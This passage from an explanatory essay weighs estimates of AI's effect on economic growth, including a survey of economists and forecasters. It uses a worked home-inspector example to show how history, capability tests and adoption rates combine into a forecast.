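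Catastrophic harm is missing as well. If AI had a 1 in 100 chance of destroying half of the economy, the expected loss would be 0.5 per cent of output, which is most of the gain Acemoglu estimates. A forecaster should report such a risk separately, because averaging would produce a slight net gain and hide both the likely small gain and the unlikely disaster. A disaster on this scale would also kill people as well as reduce output.

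### More recent estimates

Economists and companies have produced many other estimates, which vary widely. Arnon combines the two methods, taking the size of the gain from tasks and its timing from the spread of personal computers, the internet and cloud computing. He expects AI to raise output by 1.5 per cent by 2035, nearly 3 per cent by 2055 and 3.7 per cent by 2075. He keeps the 23 per cent from the computer-vision study as his starting value for *F*, so his forecast would be about twice as high if half of the exposed tasks were worth automating.

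Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, starts from recent investment in software and other intangible assets. His results appear in a notice for a talk at MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, has published a range for the countries most exposed to AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compares that range with Arnon's.

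| Estimate | Points added to yearly growth | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Arnon | 0.2 at the peak, in 2032 | total factor productivity |
| OECD | 0.4 to 1.3 | output per hour |
| Haskel, United States | up to 1.0 | output per hour |
| Haskel, Europe | about 0.3 | output per hour |
| Anthropic | 1.8, later cut by about half | output per hour |

Anthropic has a commercial interest in a high figure, although it published the correction itself. It says its 1.8 estimate was not a prediction. Anthropic assumed that firms everywhere would adopt 2025 models within ten years, which makes the estimate too high, and that the models would never improve, which makes it too low.

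### Do experts disagree about AI or about its effects?

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with excellent forecasting records and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030, then forecast the American economy in each case. In the rapid scenario, AI is better than people at most mental and physical tasks, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

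On average, the economists gave slow progress a probability of 38.6 per cent, moderate progress 47.4 per cent and rapid progress 14 per cent. Their median forecasts for yearly growth around 2030 were 2.0, 2.6 and 3.3 per cent. Weighting each forecast by its probability gives:

*0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5 per cent*

This matches the economists' median when they forecast growth without assuming a scenario. The average depends little on the chance of rapid progress. If that chance goes from 14 to 50 per cent, and the chances of the other two scenarios shrink in proportion, the average rises only to about 2.8 per cent. If the chance stays at 14 per cent but rapid progress would bring growth of 10 per cent, the average rises to 3.4 per cent.

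The researchers made a similar point with a more careful calculation. About 84 per cent of the variation in the 2030 growth forecasts came from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about how AI would affect growth at a given level of ability accounted for 16.1 per cent, and disagreement about how able AI would be accounted for only 0.3 per cent. In 2025, however, the economist Tom Cunningham had concluded that people mostly disagree about the AI, not the economics.

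The figure of 0.3 per cent is probably too low. Karger and colleagues combined slow and moderate progress into one scenario for this calculation, so disagreement about which of the two would happen counted as disagreement about effects. Two economists could also imagine different machines when they read the same description of rapid progress. The researchers accept that these differences may have inflated the figure for effects but doubt that they explain much of it, because respondents who departed from the description mostly did so in the same way, expecting less capable robots and more capable software than it described.

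*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same survey, reports that the economists explained their forecasts by pointing to the decades that passed before electricity, cars and personal computers raised productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and wars. Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5 per cent in 2050, below the American average of about 4 per cent between 1951 and 1973.

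That is a reasonable use of history if AI in 2050 is a tool that people have to learn and organise their work around, but much less so if AI does most human work, including the reorganising. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to past data, which the survey displayed prominently next to the questions. But some of the economists' reasons would still apply if AI did most human work, because power stations take time to build no matter how clever the designer is.

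### Which parts of a forecast can history supply?

A forecaster can use both history and capabilities by dividing the question. Anthropic, for example, uses the job of a home inspector, who visits a house and writes a report for the buyer, to show how a task that AI can't speed up may limit the gains from the tasks it can. Suppose each inspection takes eight hours, three for writing and five for travelling and looking around, and a forecaster in 2026 wants to know how much time AI will save by 2031.

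A forecaster first needs to know how fast AI is improving and getting cheaper. She has to estimate that trend from AI's own record, but she can use other technologies to judge how far to trust it. Farmer and Lafond's pooled forecast errors are suitable for this, at least while people still do most of the engineering.

Next she needs to know what the improved system can do. Older technologies are almost useless for this, because she can't learn from the history of cameras and typewriters whether a language model will overlook a crack in a photograph. She has to give current systems some real photographs and reports, count their mistakes, and see how fast the number is falling. A general score, such as Epoch's index, helps her only if it has tracked performance on this kind of work.

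History is useful again for forecasting adoption. Arnon found that personal computers, the internet and cloud computing each reached 40 to 50 per cent of workers by the end of their first decade. Much the same causes affect how quickly inspectors adopt AI, since they also have to learn a new tool, and their employers and insurers have to accept it. She might guess that half of inspectors will use AI for their reports by 2031.

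She also learns from past technologies to look for the bottleneck, the step that the machine doesn't touch. If AI cuts writing time by 80 per cent, it saves 2.4 of the eight hours, or 30 per cent. If half of inspectors use it, the average saving is 15 per cent. Even if it wrote reports instantly, it could not save an inspector more than 37.5 per cent.

All this changes if AI can also do the complementary work. Suppose she thinks there is 1 chance in 10 that a drone or robot will carry out the visit by 2031, and that this would save 90 per cent of the time for the half of inspectors who adopt it. The average saving would then be 45 per cent, and her overall forecast becomes:

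*0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 45 = 18 per cent*

A quarter of the expected saving comes from an outcome she considers unlikely. She can't derive the 1 in 10 chance from earlier office tools, because none of them could visit a house. She also can't use them to predict what would follow. For example, a bank might accept a daily report from a camera in the wall, and then nobody would need an inspection before a sale. She can only infer from history that some delays would remain, such as the time a legislature takes to change the rules on who may certify a house.

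She would do better to report both outcomes, 15 per cent and 45 per cent, than their average of 18 per cent, because an inspector deciding whether to train an apprentice needs to know about the small chance of a very large change.

### How have forecasters done so far?

Finally, a forecaster can learn from the past how people like her tend to go wrong. Experts have recently been too cautious in predicting what AI can do. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported that recent test results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Christiano and Yudkowsky also underestimated progress in their bet on the mathematical Olympiad.

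Forecasts of economic effects, by contrast, have often been too optimistic. Aghion and Bunel recall that people expected the digital revolution to raise growth permanently. Instead, American productivity growth fell from 2.2 per cent a year in 1996–2007 to 1.0 per cent in 2008–17, while smartphones and social networks were spreading. Economists still disagree about why. Some think the statistics miss the benefits, and others think the new products mostly improved people's entertainment. Aghion and Bunel stress a third explanation, that a few giant companies came to control whole markets and discouraged new firms from entering them. This could happen again with AI, since some of the same companies already control much of the data and computing power it needs.

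These cases suggest that a forecaster should expect AI to improve faster than experts predict, and to affect the economy later than enthusiasts predict. The first correction is better supported, because it comes from recent forecasts about AI itself. The second comes mostly from technologies that people had to put to use, so it becomes less relevant as AI does more of that work. There are also few forecasts to check, because people remember striking failures better than dull successes, and the most careful forecasts of AI's economic effects are for 2030 or later.

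The first correction may already be under way. When a separate panel of experts answered similar questions in February 2026, they gave rapid progress a higher probability than the main survey's respondents had. But Karger and colleagues found little difference between the two groups' economic forecasts.
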